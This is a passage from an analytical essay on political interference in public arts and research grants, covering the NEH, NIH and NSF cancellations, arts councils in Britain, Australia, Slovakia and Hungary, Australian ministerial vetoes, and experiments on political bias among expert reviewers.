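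McMahon held that the officials' motive settled whether they were screening for viewpoint, and that it made no difference whether the DEI label was accurate. ChatGPT was asked whether a project related to DEI, and a book attacking DEI programmes would also relate to it. That question alone would suggest that officials were excluding a subject. But the executive orders behind the search aimed to stop people from promoting DEI, and the officials took a yes from ChatGPT as a sign that a project did.

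### What the rulings have restored

McMahon suspended the cancellations in the summer of 2025, but she did not order the NEH to pay, because she thought that order would have to come from the Court of Federal Claims. The Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, told its members that the NEH had said it would release no more money during the litigation. The writer Elizabeth Kadetsky had a $60,000 grant for a book about a temple theft, which was due to run from May 2025 to April 2026. The final ruling came a week after that period ended. It ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters, but it also did not require immediate payment.

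The government appealed in July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. In August McMahon set aside 2.5% of the grant money for possible lawyers' fees, so the grantees may lose a little money even if they win completely. She had earlier dismissed the plaintiffs' claims about closed programmes, staff cuts and future funding. Her ruling therefore protects grants the NEH had already promised but does little to secure new ones.

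A parallel case in California covers researchers at the state's public university, some with NEH grants and others with science grants. In *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit kept most of an order protecting the grants. Grants that agencies had ended for promoting DEI stayed protected because the researchers' free-speech claim was likely to succeed. The judges reversed the order for grants that agencies had ended with an unexplained form letter. Those claims rest on administrative law and probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, as the law firm Farella Braun + Martel's *Thakur v. Trump Litigation* explains. The Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal on 16 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* (2026).

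This division gives officials an incentive not to write down ideological reasons, which would give the grantee a strong case. When they give no reason, the grantee has a weaker case in a slower court. The plaintiffs in McMahon's case overcame the problem only by forcing disclosure. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which explained how the grants had been chosen. After McMahon ordered a proper search, it produced about 3,700 more, including the spreadsheets and the ChatGPT prompt.

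### Britain and Australia

Arts Council England, which took over the Arts Council of Great Britain's work in England in 1994, depends much more on ministers' restraint. In February 2022 the culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, told it to move money out of London, and the council planned to shift about £24 million a year. That November it dropped English National Opera from its regular funding and offered the company £17 million over three years to help it move out of London. After protests the council gave the company more money and time, and the opera agreed to make Greater Manchester its main base.

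Dorries's instruction is compatible with the arm's-length principle, at least on paper, because regional balance is a broad aim that does not depend on anyone's opinions. Funding was also skewed towards London. A 2013 report, *Rebalancing Our Cultural Capital*, estimated that the council spent about £20 of taxpayers' money per head in London and £3.60 in the rest of England, although London's theatres also serve visitors. But a specific enough aim can nearly determine who loses funding. A large, quick cut to London was always likely to fall on a big company, and the council had to defend the choice.

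The council's guidance of early 2024 dealt more directly with speech. In it, the council warned the organisations it funded that "overtly political or activist" statements, including those by individuals linked to them, could put their reputation and funding agreements at risk. After an outcry, the council rewrote the passage and said it had not meant to restrict anyone's expression. Documents that the actors' union Equity obtained showed that the council and the culture ministry had discussed reputational risk over the war in Gaza shortly before the guidance came out. The warning applied to all political views, but such warnings can do most to discourage whichever opinions are causing ministers trouble at the time.

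Margaret Hodge, a Labour peer and former culture minister, reviewed Arts Council England for the present government. Her report, *Arts Council England* (2025), recommended keeping the council and strengthening the arm's-length principle "at all levels of government". The Museums Association's *A new era for culture in England* (2026) reported her saying that politicians had tried to gain more control over the council's decisions in recent years and that "this has to stop". Conservative ministers were in office for most of those years, so a Labour government had little to lose by agreeing. A questioner at a UK Parliament committee hearing told her that the government had accepted every recommendation. Hodge also wants a new strategy for the council that reflects "the government's ambition of excellence for all", which follows the usual arrangement in which ministers set the aims and the council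 interprets them.

The board of Creative Australia, the national arts council, overrode the council's own choice of artist for the 2026 Venice Biennale. The council chose Khaled Sabsabi to represent Australia in February 2025. Within a week, a newspaper and an opposition senator had drawn attention to his old works, including a 2007 video that used footage of Hassan Nasrallah, then the leader of Hezbollah. The board withdrew the invitation the same day the senator asked about the works in Parliament, saying that a long dispute would endanger public support for the arts. The arts minister, Tony Burke, had telephoned the chief executive that day, but he denied telling the council what to do.

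Staff and a board member resigned, many artists protested, and an outside review found a series of missteps in how the council had prepared for and handled the controversy. The board reinstated Sabsabi in July 2025. The council's independence from the minister had not protected him, because a board that fears for its budget can do what it thinks the government wants without being told. He was reinstated because the arts world protested, and an unknown applicant whom a panel quietly rejected could not have counted on that support.

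### Slovakia and Hungary

A 2014 law created Slovakia's arts fund on the arm's-length model, with expert committees to assess projects and a board to approve awards. In 2024 Robert Fico's government amended the law to enlarge the board from nine members to thirteen, give the culture minister, Martina Šimkovičová, enough appointments to control it, and let it depart from the experts' recommendations. The board has since refused projects that the committees recommended. Šimkovičová, a nominee of the nationalist Slovak National Party, says that culture should be Slovak and that liberal circles used to keep the money for themselves.

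Hungary's government kept the National Cultural Fund but gave a friendly institution influence over its grants. The Hungarian Academy of Arts began in 1992 as a private association of mostly conservative artists. In 2011 Viktor Orbán's government made it a public body and wrote it into the new constitution. Its members received monthly allowances. The academy took over the Műcsarnok, one of Budapest's main exhibition halls, and gained the right to name a third of the members of the committees that award the fund's money. The minister named another third. György Fekete, the academy's president, said openly that he expected members to show commitment to the nation.

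Both governments had the votes to change the law, so neither needed to break it, and both kept the committees, forms and deadlines that make a fund look independent. Any future government with a majority, left or right, could do the same to a fund for AI money. Hungary's method also lasts longer, because the academy's members hold their seats for life and keep them even if the opposition wins an election.

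### Do panels favour their own circle?

Critics in many countries make reasonable versions of Šimkovičová's complaint. People who work in the arts sit on the grant panels, know many of the applicants and will apply for grants themselves the next year. If most panel members also share a political outlook, these critics argue, an arm's-length council protects that outlook from the voters whose taxes fund the council.

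There is good evidence that people who work in the arts share a political outlook. *Panic!*, a 2018 report by the sociologists Orian Brook, Dave O'Brien and Mark Taylor, used a national survey to compare attitudes across British industries and found that people in creative jobs were the most left-wing and socially liberal. Panels are drawn from this group, but the survey does not show how they vote on applications, and a reviewer can admire a play while disliking its politics.

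Some cases show screening by people on the left. In 2022 a community foundation distributing Arts Council England money awarded a small grant to LGB Alliance, a charity that opposes including transgender issues in gay-rights campaigning, for a film about gay men's lives. The foundation withdrew the grant after complaints. At a staff meeting, a senior council official called the award a mistake and criticised the charity's views. Denise Fahmy, an employee who objected, later won a harassment claim against the council. The film's topic would have been unremarkable from another applicant, so the withdrawal fails the same test as the NEA's gender policy, though it involved far fewer grants than the NEH cancellations.

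Councils can also build a point of view into their criteria. Arts Council England asks the organisations it funds to show progress on inclusivity and environmental responsibility under its *Let's Create* strategy. A theatre can meet these requirements without believing in them, but one that thinks they are misguided has to pretend to agree or not apply. Hodge called for a less prescriptive strategy and found almost universal criticism of the council's application process and reporting demands. That criticism is more about burden than politics, so a fund could act on it without deciding who is right about the politics.

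Defenders of panels reply that somebody has to judge quality and that ministers would do it worse. The NEH case strongly supports them, since two outsiders with no ties to the humanities profession mistook a biblical manuscript project for a diversity programme. The defenders' other reply, that professional standards keep politics out, has much weaker support. American law has not relied on those standards since 1990, when Congress required the NEA's panels to include lay members and people with diverse artistic and cultural views, and barred panellists from judging their own applications.

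### Which protections held

| Body | How long its main protection lasted | What broke it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEA | About 25 years, from 1965 | Congress's obscenity rule and the chair's vetoes | Artists won a settlement, then Congress cut the budget |
| NEH | 60 years, from 1965 | DOGE officials overruled the acting chair | A court voided the cancellations after 13 months; the government appealed |
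| Arts Council England | Since 1994, still partly in place | Detailed instructions and informal pressure | The government promised to strengthen it |
| Creative Australia | Less than a week, in Sabsabi's case | The board's fear of a political row | The board reinstated him within five months |
| Slovakia's arts fund | About ten years | A new law and new board members | The minister's appointees kept control |
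| Hungary's National Cultural Fund | Nearly 20 years, from 1993 | A new law that gave the academy seats | The academy gained a lasting share of decisions |

These bodies worked normally for long periods, which is some evidence that arm's length does more than Williams allowed, but this lasted while governments saw little to gain from interfering. Expert panels alone did not prevent interference, because in every case they only advised and someone above them could overrule them. The American endowments had the best protection, since grantees could sue under a constitution that no ordinary majority can amend, but it still came too late for anyone with a one-year fellowship. None of the bodies had a defence against the government that supplied its budget. A fund with its own capital would at least avoid annual requests for money, although the people who appoint its board would still matter as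 much as they did in Bratislava.

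## Who overrules research councils?

Research councils work under much the same arm's-length arrangement as arts councils, and have a stronger case for it because few ministers can judge a proposal in particle physics. Politicians have still overruled them. Australian ministers blocked a few grants at a time, and American officials cancelled thousands in 2025.

### From budget to award

*Australian Research Council Amendment (Review Response) Bill 2023*, a briefing by Prior and Brennan for Australia's parliament, describes how the Australian Research Council (ARC) awarded its funding until 2024. Parliament set the yearly sum. The education minister divided it between programmes and approved the rules on who could apply and how assessors would judge applications. At least two specialists assessed each application, and the applicant could reply. At least two members of the College of Experts,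 a standing group of about 300 academics, then used those assessments to rank the applications. A selection committee discussed the ranking and advised the chief executive, who sent the minister a list. The council could not pay anyone without the minister's approval. In the rounds for 2023 and 2024, 17.7% of applications succeeded.

A minister can change a research council's budget, the split between programmes or the rules before anyone applies. After expert review, a minister may be able to refuse a recommended project or order the council to stop funding one that has begun.

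### The Haldane principle

In Britain, a convention called the Haldane principle discourages ministers from choosing individual research projects. It is named after Richard Haldane, who led a 1918 inquiry into the organisation of government, but the historian David Edgerton has argued that politicians attached his name to the idea only in the 1960s.

The UK Parliament wrote the convention into law in the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017*, which also created UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that oversees the research councils. The minister must "have regard to" the principle when giving UKRI money or setting conditions or issuing directions about that money. Naomi Weir, who followed the bill for a science lobby group, quotes the Act's definition of the principle, under which decisions on individual proposals are "best taken following an evaluation of the quality and likely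 impact".

A minister who has regard to a principle must consider it but can still depart from it. The definition also doesn't specify who makes the decision, so a minister who read the reviews and then picked different projects could claim to have followed the principle. Prior and Brennan quote a stricter version, popular with Australian academics, in which researchers decide through peer review.

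The principle also covers only research proposals. In October 2023 the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, published a letter to UKRI attacking two academics, Kate Sang and Kamna Patel, for their social media posts. Both sat on a group that advised Research England, the part of UKRI that funds English universities, on equality and diversity. Donelan suggested that Sang had shown support for Hamas. Sang had in fact shared a newspaper story about the government's plans to crack down on such support and called it disturbing.

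UKRI suspended the group within days and opened an investigation, which found no evidence that its members had broken any rules. In March 2024 Donelan withdrew her accusation against Sang, and her department paid Sang £15,000. The Haldane principle offered no protection because the dispute did not involve a grant. Like Creative Australia in its treatment of Khaled Sabsabi, UKRI was an independent body that gave way to a politician's complaint before looking at the evidence.

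### Ministerial vetoes in Australia

Australian ministers normally approved every grant the Australian Research Council recommended. Before 2024, four ministers refused grants in cases that later became public, and a fifth has done so since Parliament changed the law.

| Years | Minister | Party | Grants refused | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | Brendan Nelson | Liberal | 10 | Reportedly poor value for money |
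| 2017–18 | Simon Birmingham | Liberal | 11 | Poor use of taxpayers' money |
| 2020 | Dan Tehan | Liberal | 5 | National security |
| 2021 | Stuart Robert | Liberal | 6 | Poor value and not in the national interest |
| 2026 | Jason Clare | Labor | 13 | Security, defence or international relations |

The Australian newspaper revealed Nelson's first refusals in December 2004. *Shades of the Bush Administration* (2004) records that nobody outside government knew at the time which projects he had refused or why. When a vice-chancellor complained, Nelson asked the ARC's board to set up a "community standards committee" to vet the experts' decisions.

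The board declined. Nelson announced that he would abolish it and appointed three lay people to comment on applications. According to Times Higher Education's *Minister's grants veto slammed* (2005), one of them was Paddy McGuinness, a conservative magazine editor who admitted that he did not fully understand peer review but thought it had become "mutual back-scratching". Nelson then refused seven more grants. Parliament removed the board in 2006, leaving nobody between the minister and the chief executive.

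*Ministers should not choose research projects* (Norton, 2018) recounts that Birmingham's refusals stayed secret until October 2018, when the Labor senator Kim Carr questioned ARC officials at a hearing. Birmingham replied that taxpayers would rather not spend A$223,000 on a project such as "Post orientalist arts of the Strait of Gibraltar". But the next minister, Tehan, who belonged to the same party, funded four of the 11 projects, according to Powell in *Education minister reverses research veto*. His decision suggests that he did not consider those four a waste of money.

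Researchers learned of Robert's six refusals from the media on Christmas Eve 2021, as Research Professional News' *Pressure grows on education minister over “interference” in Australian Research Council awards* reported. The Conversation's *As the Senate discusses research and ministerial vetoes, here’s one idea* lists literature, China and climate action among the subjects of the refused projects. Two members of the College of Experts resigned in protest. The resignations matter because peer review depends on academics who give up their time believing that their advice will be used.

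All 27 grants that Nelson, Birmingham and Robert refused on grounds of value were in the humanities and social sciences. This is good evidence that the ministers distrusted those subjects, but much weaker evidence of viewpoint screening, because nobody knows whether Robert would have approved a study of climate campaigners by someone who opposed them. The ministers' one-line reasons make the question almost impossible to settle.

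### The 2024 law and its exceptions

An independent review recommended in 2023 that ministers lose most of this power. A law that took effect in July 2024 restored a board, which now approves most grants and appoints the chief executive. The minister chooses the board's members, most of whom must have substantial research experience. The conservative Coalition, whose ministers had made every recorded veto, opposed the law, as InnovationAus' *Govt research vetoes stamped out* reported.

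The minister kept the power to approve grants in three large programmes, including research centres that receive between A$1 million and A$5 million a year for up to seven years. The minister can also block or end any grant for reasons of security, defence or international relations, but must tell Parliament. Prior and Brennan thought the wording still left wide discretion.

In May 2026 Clare, the Labor minister who had promised to stop ministers from treating the council as a "political plaything", used the security power to block 13 grants, more than any of his predecessors in the table. *Labor minister vetos research grants on national security grounds* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that six were for fundamental research and that the ARC would give no details. Some of the 13 may well have carried real risks of espionage, but nobody outside government can check, just as nobody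 could check the five that Tehan blocked.

Clare has also influenced the council without using a veto. In early 2025 he asked it to review an A$870,000 fellowship held by Randa Abdel-Fattah, a sociologist and pro-Palestinian campaigner, after a newspaper reported that she had boasted of bending research rules. The ARC suspended the grant, according to Times Higher Education's *Research grant suspension ‘about probity, not politics’* (2025). The investigation took ten months. By her account, published by the left-wing World Socialist Web Site (2025), it cleared her and the ARC restored the money. A funder should investigate such an allegation, but a minister who asks for a review of one outspoken critic gives other grantees a reason to keep quiet.

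In March 2026 Clare told the ARC that he expected it to back research that supports an "inclusive national identity built around our shared values". He also asked the board to consider whether applicants had obeyed hate-speech laws. The first instruction favours an opinion, because a scholar who argued that Australia's inclusive identity was a success would fit it better than an equally good scholar who argued that it was a failure. Clare, a Labor minister, wrote it two years after taking politics out of the grants process.

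### The American cancellations

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for most publicly funded medical research in the United States, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) supports most other sciences. At the NIH, two rounds of independent reviewers assess an application before officials at one of the agency's institutes decide whether to fund it. Most awards last five years.

In *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups*, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) counted 2,291 active grants that the NIH ended between February and August 2025. The agency took back $2.45 billion of the $5.08 billion it had committed to them. Researchers had already spent the other 52%, partly on trials and experiments that they could not finish. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), using a different method that includes training programmes, counts more than 4,000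 cancellations.

Grant Witness' *NIH Report for Week of Mar 16, 2026* (2026) put the NIH money still lost at $518 million. This total is the unspent money in grants that remain cancelled or frozen, so it excludes restored grants (Scott and Ross, *NIH data updates*, 2026). The gap between $2.45 billion and $518 million therefore suggests that courts and officials have restored most of the money.

For the NSF, Grant Witness' *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* (2026) gave a figure of $693 million. The grant-software company Granted AI counts 1,752 NSF cancellations, almost half of them in science education. Its article misdates the cancellations, so the count may be unreliable, but education grants were an obvious target because many aimed to bring under-represented students into science.

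### How officials chose the grants

The ACLU's *Complaint* (2026), filed in September on behalf of 17 researchers, gives the fullest account of the NIH's method. It alleges that NIH leaders and staff from DOGE, the office that cancelled the humanities grants, ended grants containing words linked to DEI and gender identity, and later added climate change, vaccine hesitancy and misinformation to the search. No court has yet tested these allegations. Researchers allege a similar keyword search at the NSF, while the government says it ended grants that no longer fitted its priorities, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026).

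Keyword searches are a crude way to screen opinions. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* describes a cancelled cell-biology grant whose abstract mentioned the "diversity" of certain cells, though the reason for the cancellation is unclear. A keyword search, like DOGE's question to ChatGPT about humanities grants, cannot distinguish support for a policy from criticism of it.

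The ACLU also alleges that the NIH now uses software to search existing grants and new applications for 235 terms, including "gender", "diverse" and "climate change", and tells researchers to remove them or lose the money. Arghavan Salles, a Stanford surgeon, has studied sexual harassment for more than 15 years. By her own account, she censored herself when she applied for a new award in January 2026, describing that work without the words "gender", "equity" or "sexual".

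Trump's executive order of 7 August 2025, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, made political review routine by telling agencies to have senior appointees review grants. These are mostly people chosen by the President or the administration, not career officials. According to the law firm Steptoe's *New Executive Order Reshapes Federal Grantmaking*, appointees must treat peer review as advisory, must not "routinely defer" to it, and must refuse work that promotes illegal immigration, "anti-American values" or the view that sex is not binary. Agencies must also write terms into new grants that make the grants easier to cancel.

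The order therefore made overrides routine instead of exceptional. An American appointee now has to justify agreeing with the experts too often, whereas Australian ministers had to pick out individual projects to reject and risk embarrassment in the Senate.

### Where the lawsuits stand

In June 2025 William Young, a federal judge in Boston, found hundreds of NIH grant terminations "void and illegal" (Waldman, 2025, *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*). Young said he would be blind not to call out racial discrimination.

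That August, the Supreme Court left in place Young's ruling against the NIH's internal policies but blocked his order restoring the grants, because claims for money under a grant probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims. As the Ninth Circuit later explained, that court can generally award money but cannot order an agency to reinstate a grant. A researcher could therefore win a ruling against the policy without getting the grant back.

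Researchers at the University of California did better with a free-speech argument, and in November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, leaving the order in their favor in place. Estimates of the money involved range from $150 million (Daily Bruin, *Supreme Court will not hear Trump administration’s appeal regarding UC grant suspension*, 2026) to roughly a billion dollars (LAist, *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies*, 2026), probably because they count different grants. The order is preliminary, and the government could return to the Supreme Court after a final judgment. The researchers' challenge to cuts at the Energy Department is still undecided.

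Another federal judge, in Massachusetts, has ruled that the administration cannot use a change of policy to rewrite the terms of grants it has already awarded, according to Law360's *Judge Says OMB Can't Change Grant Terms After Award*. She later refused to suspend that ruling. Like the NEH ruling, these decisions do little for people applying for new grants, whom the August 2025 order will affect most.

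### Diversity criteria as a screen

Conservatives argue that American funders were already screening opinions before 2025, through diversity criteria. Some of these criteria were mild. NSF reviewers score each proposal for intellectual merit and for "broader impacts" on society. Congress has listed greater participation by women and under-represented minorities as one of these impacts, alongside economic competitiveness and national security, so applicants could choose a different one.

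The Energy Department's science office went further. From late 2022 it required each application to include a plan for "inclusive and equitable research," which reviewers assessed. Applicants had to write one even if they thought such plans pointless or wrong. The Trump administration dropped the rule in January 2025.

The clearest case of screening comes from hiring, not grants. In 2018–19 the University of California, Berkeley ran a joint search for several life sciences posts and received 893 applications that met the basic qualifications. A committee first read only the candidates' statements about diversity, equity and inclusion, and rejected 679 candidates (76%) before anyone considered their research.

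Some of those statements were presumably thin, and a record of mentoring students is relevant to a teaching job. But Berkeley's scoring guide gave low marks to candidates who said they would ignore students' backgrounds and treat everyone the same. A candidate with the opposite view could score well, so this was viewpoint screening. The figures come from one experiment at one campus and don't show how many candidates failed for their opinions. The University of California stopped requiring diversity statements in 2025.

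In October 2024 Ted Cruz's Republican staff on the Senate Commerce Committee claimed that the NSF had spent more than $2 billion since 2021 on 3,483 grants that promoted DEI or "neo-Marxist" ideas. Their list, which began with a keyword search, was unreliable. ProPublica found that it included a study of mint plants, apparently because the application contained "diversify" and "female". The writer Scott Alexander read 100 randomly chosen grants from the list and judged that about 40 fit Cruz's description, 20 were borderline and 40 were wrongly included.

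If Alexander's sample is representative of the whole list, roughly 1,400 grants belong on it, or 2,100 counting the borderline ones. The NSF makes about 10,000 awards a year, so that is around 4% to 6% of its grants over the period. Even an accurate count would show only what the NSF funded. To show that it screened for viewpoint, Cruz's staff would have needed evidence that it rejected equally good proposals with other views.

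Alexander found that many of the wrongly listed grants were ordinary science with a sentence or two about helping women or minorities. Some applicants surely meant it, but others probably wrote what they thought reviewers wanted. Salles had to remove words from her application, and these scientists may have felt they had to add some. A weak diversity paragraph could lose an applicant some points, but a flagged word in 2025 could end a project halfway through.

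### Should elected officials decide?

Politicians of several parties argue that the public's representatives should control public money. Amanda Vanstone, a former Liberal education minister who recalled refusing some grants in the 1990s, told a Senate hearing in 2006 that there was no point in sending projects to a minister just to be rubber-stamped. In a speech quoted in Campus Morning Mail's *Over-ruling the ARC started way back*, she said elections would be "a joke" if ministers never overrode advice. Labor senators also defended the ministerial veto as a means of accountability before their party decided to limit it.

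The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* in the California case makes the argument more fully. It argues that somebody has to use judgement because the NSF funds only about 10,000 of 50,000 proposals a year under very broad criteria, and that reviewers, like DOGE staff, are unelected. The government's lawyers quote Antonin Scalia's view that favouring some opinions over others is the business of government and the main reason for electing it. They add that President Biden favoured grants that advanced racial equity, which is true and a fair comparison for new awards.

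Their precedent for cancelling existing grants is much weaker. The passage they cite from Biden's 2021 order told agencies to consider undoing grant terminations and restrictions that Trump had ordered in 2020.

Voters can also hold ministers accountable only for vetoes they know about. Birmingham's vetoes became public only because a senator knew what to ask, and Robert's emerged on Christmas Eve. Disclosure would help, but few people would change their vote over six humanities grants, so a minister can refuse them at almost no political risk. Elections are a much better check on a decision to halve the humanities budget, which a government would have to announce and defend.

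It also matters which elected officials decide. Congress set up the NIH's system of review and wrote diversity into the NSF's criteria. When the President's appointees set these aside, they overrule elected legislators as well as professors. A legislature that dislikes a criterion can repeal it, and everyone will know the new rule in advance.

The strongest practical objection to letting presidents cancel grants is that any five-year grant will run through at least one presidential inauguration. If each new president may cancel whatever the last one liked, a careful researcher will avoid long projects on subjects that divide the parties. Elected governments have a good claim to set budgets and priorities for future rounds, and some claim to stop a dangerous project. They have a very weak claim to end properly awarded work because they dislike its conclusions, and when they do, the public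 loses the money already spent on it.

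## Do expert reviewers reject views they dislike?

When ministers lose the power to choose grants, it usually goes to academics, who tend to be well to the left of the voters who pay for the grants. Honeycutt and Jussim (2023), in *Political Bias in the Social Sciences*, cite a count of faculty at highly ranked American universities and colleges in which registered Democrats outnumbered Republicans by 3 to 1 in economics and 42 to 1 in anthropology. In Norway, 82% of social scientists support one of four left-wing or green parties, against 44% of voters, according to a talk by Finseraas, *Ideologiske skjevheter i (trygde)forskningen*. But reviewers with strong opinions can still judge work fairly, so the relevant evidence is how they judge it.

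### Same study, opposite conclusion

In an early test in 1975, Abramowitz et al. sent psychologists a short report comparing the mental health of student political activists with that of other students. Some reviewers read that the activists were healthier, and others read the same report with the two groups swapped. All of them thought they were trying out a new rating form.

*Political diversity will improve social psychological science* (Duarte et al., 2015) describes an experiment by Abramowitz et al. in which the more liberal reviewers found a paper more publishable when the activists in it came out healthier. The less liberal reviewers showed no such bias. The sample had no identifiable conservatives, so nobody knows whether they would have shown the opposite bias. Duarte et al. treat the experiment as strong evidence of discrimination. Abramowitz et al. concluded more cautiously that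 politics sometimes swayed the overall verdict but mostly made no difference when reviewers rated specific points of scientific quality. A fund could use this finding at little cost by asking for separate marks on specific criteria before anyone gives an overall opinion.

Stephen Ceci, Douglas Peters and Jonathan Plotkin ran a similar test in 1985 on about 150 university ethics boards, which are supposed to check how researchers treat the people they study. Some of the invented proposals set out to find discrimination against ethnic minorities, and others discrimination against white men. The boards approved the second kind less often, although the proposals were otherwise identical. Some members may have feared bad press more than they disliked the hypothesis, but that would still be viewpoint screening, because approval depended on the view being tested.

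Both experiments are decades old. In the more recent *Ideological biases in research evaluations* (2022), Finseraas, Midtbøen and Thorbjørnsrud asked Norwegian researchers to judge an invented trial of meetings between ethnic Norwegians and newly arrived refugees. In one version the meetings made participants' attitudes more liberal, and in the other they made them less liberal. Researchers who read the less liberal result rated the same trial lower in quality and importance. Changing the conclusion of a study about robots in elderly care did not affect its ratings.

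Some of this may be reasonable suspicion. If a reviewer has good reason to expect that meetings between groups reduce prejudice, a trial that finds the opposite is more likely to contain a mistake. But the reviewers could read the design they were rating, and they also judged the unwelcome result less important, when a surprising result from a sound trial should be more important.

Politics also affects how researchers do their own work. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed an experiment in which 71 teams used the same data to study whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The 158 researchers first said whether they wanted tougher or looser immigration laws. Teams that wanted looser laws tended to find that immigration raised support for welfare, while teams that wanted tougher laws tended to find that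 immigration lowered it. The difference was equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all estimates, and five choices of method explained about two-thirds of it. One of these choices was whether to count all immigrants in a country or only each year's arrivals.

Other participants then graded each team's method without knowing whose it was or what result it gave. On a standardised scale, the moderate teams averaged 0.35, the anti-immigration teams 0.03 and the pro-immigration teams −0.33. Few participants had strong anti-immigration views, so if the graders had been rewarding their own side, the pro-immigration teams should have done better. Borjas and Breznau call their analysis exploratory. Only nine teams counted as anti-immigration, and the gap in estimates was small until they adjusted for the researchers' disciplines. Still, the grading is encouraging for funders,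 since reviewers who could not see the political result seem to have judged the method. A panel could similarly mark an applicant's methods before reading what the applicant expects to find.

Defenders of academic research often cite Diego Reinero, Jay Van Bavel and colleagues, who examined 194 psychology studies that other scientists had tried to repeat and found that left-leaning findings held up as often as right-leaning ones. Reinero and Van Bavel publicised the result in Scientific American's *Researchers' Politics Don't Undermine Their Scientific Results*. Honeycutt and Jussim reply that at most 24 of the 194 studies leaned either way, far too few to detect a difference. They expect no difference, because so many other things affect whether a result holds up. Comparing finished studies also cannot reveal much about projects that reviewers stopped at the proposal stage.

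### What academics say they would do

The most quoted figures come from a survey by Inbar and Lammers (2012), reported in *Political Diversity in Social and Personality Psychology*. They twice invited all 1,939 people on the mailing list of a psychologists' society to take part. In the second survey, which 292 people answered, they asked whether a conservative perspective would count against a grant application or paper, and whether respondents would avoid inviting or hiring a conservative colleague. Answers ran from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"), with 4 labelled "somewhat". The quoted figures are the shares who chose 4 or more.

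| Decision | About themselves | About their colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Marking down a grant application | 23.8% | 36.9% |
| Marking down a paper | 18.6% | 34.2% |
| Not inviting someone to a symposium | 14.0% | 29.6% |
| Preferring an equally qualified liberal for a job | 37.5% | 44.1% |

The more liberal the respondents were, the more willing they were to discriminate against conservatives. But Inbar and Lammers had not asked about liberal work, so some respondents may have objected to any political slant in science. Inbar and Lammers replied that such an objection should not depend on the respondent's own politics. They added that it could not explain the hiring answers, since colleagues are allowed to have political opinions.

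In *The Liberal and Conservative Experience Across Academic Disciplines*, Nathan Honeycutt and Laura Freberg surveyed 618 academics at four California State University campuses and found that liberals and conservatives were about equally willing to discriminate against each other. In agriculture, 45.5% of conservatives were at least somewhat willing to reject a liberal job candidate, as Jacobs reported in *University Faculty Are Just Like the Rest of Us*. In education, 45.5% of liberals said the same about a conservative.

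When one political side is much larger, applicants from the smaller side are more likely to meet a hostile reviewer, even if both sides are equally prejudiced. In the California sample, 71.1% were liberals and 13.8% conservatives. Suppose that a quarter of each group would mark down an application from the other side, and that a fund picks three reviewers at random from this population. A conservative applicant then has about a 44% chance of meeting at least one hostile reviewer, and a liberal applicant about a 10% chance. When few applications succeed, one low mark is often enough to get a proposal rejected. This imbalance can arise without any unusually intolerant reviewers, so a fund that looks only for bigoted reviewers will miss most of the problem.

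These surveys are weaker evidence than the experiments because they record what people think they would do. The answers could understate or overstate discrimination. Some respondents surely hid a prejudice they were ashamed of, as Inbar and Lammers believe, and others may have admitted to a feeling that they would set aside when scoring a real application. Only 15% of those invited answered the questions about discrimination, and people who care about the subject were probably more likely to reply.

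The headline figure also depends heavily on the cutoff. Duarte et al. report from the same survey that 82% of liberals admitted at least a trace of bias against conservative grant applications, counting everyone who chose 2 or higher. Counting only those who chose "somewhat" or more lowers the share to 27%. Honeycutt and Jussim put the range across several surveys at 20% to 80%. Anyone who quotes a single figure from that range should tell readers how they chose it.

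Experiments with real proposals have sometimes failed to find a bias that many people expected. Patricia Devine, William Cox and colleagues gave real NIH proposals invented names that suggested the applicant's race and sex, then had scientists review them. They analysed the results in more than 4,500 ways and found no significant difference by race or sex over 97% of the time, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No race or gender bias seen in initial NIH grant reviews*. Cox warned that bias could more easily enter at later stages, where reviewers read less closely and are less accountable for their scores. Reviewers may be much more on guard about race and sex than about political opinions, but the method would work just as well for opinions. The political experiments described above used manuscripts, ethics forms and invented studies, and a large funder could do much better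 by testing its own reviewers on its own applications.

Reviewers also can't reject proposals that researchers never submit. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024) surveyed 470 professors about ten controversial claims. Those most confident that the claims were true reported the most self-censorship, and tenured professors reported as much as untenured ones. Some of these professors may hold back grant proposals too.

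### Rival schools of thought

Experts are also divided over scientific theories. *Publication Prejudices* (1977) describes an experiment in which Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers versions of a paper with the same procedures but different results. Some reviewers got results that supported the dominant theory in their field, and others got results that contradicted it. Reviewers rejected the paper more often when its results contradicted the theory, and they rated its methods as worse even though the methods were identical. The Norwegian experiment showed the same pattern with politics instead of a scientific theory.

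Who makes a claim can also matter. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who Said or What Said*, showed more than 2,000 economists statements by prominent economists and secretly varied the name attached. Participants agreed less when the name belonged to someone outside the mainstream or when no name was given. The cause could equally be deference to famous people or dislike of unorthodox ones, and either would put an unorthodox applicant at a disadvantage.

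Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues tested this on grants in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). They ran a real competition for research ideas at a medical school, hid the applicants' names and randomly assigned 142 reviewers to 150 proposals, which produced 2,130 scores. Reviewers gave lower scores to the most novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, the opposite of what critics of insider panels would predict. The researchers thought self-interest was an unlikely explanation. Experts can probably see more of the flaws in a proposal on their own subject.

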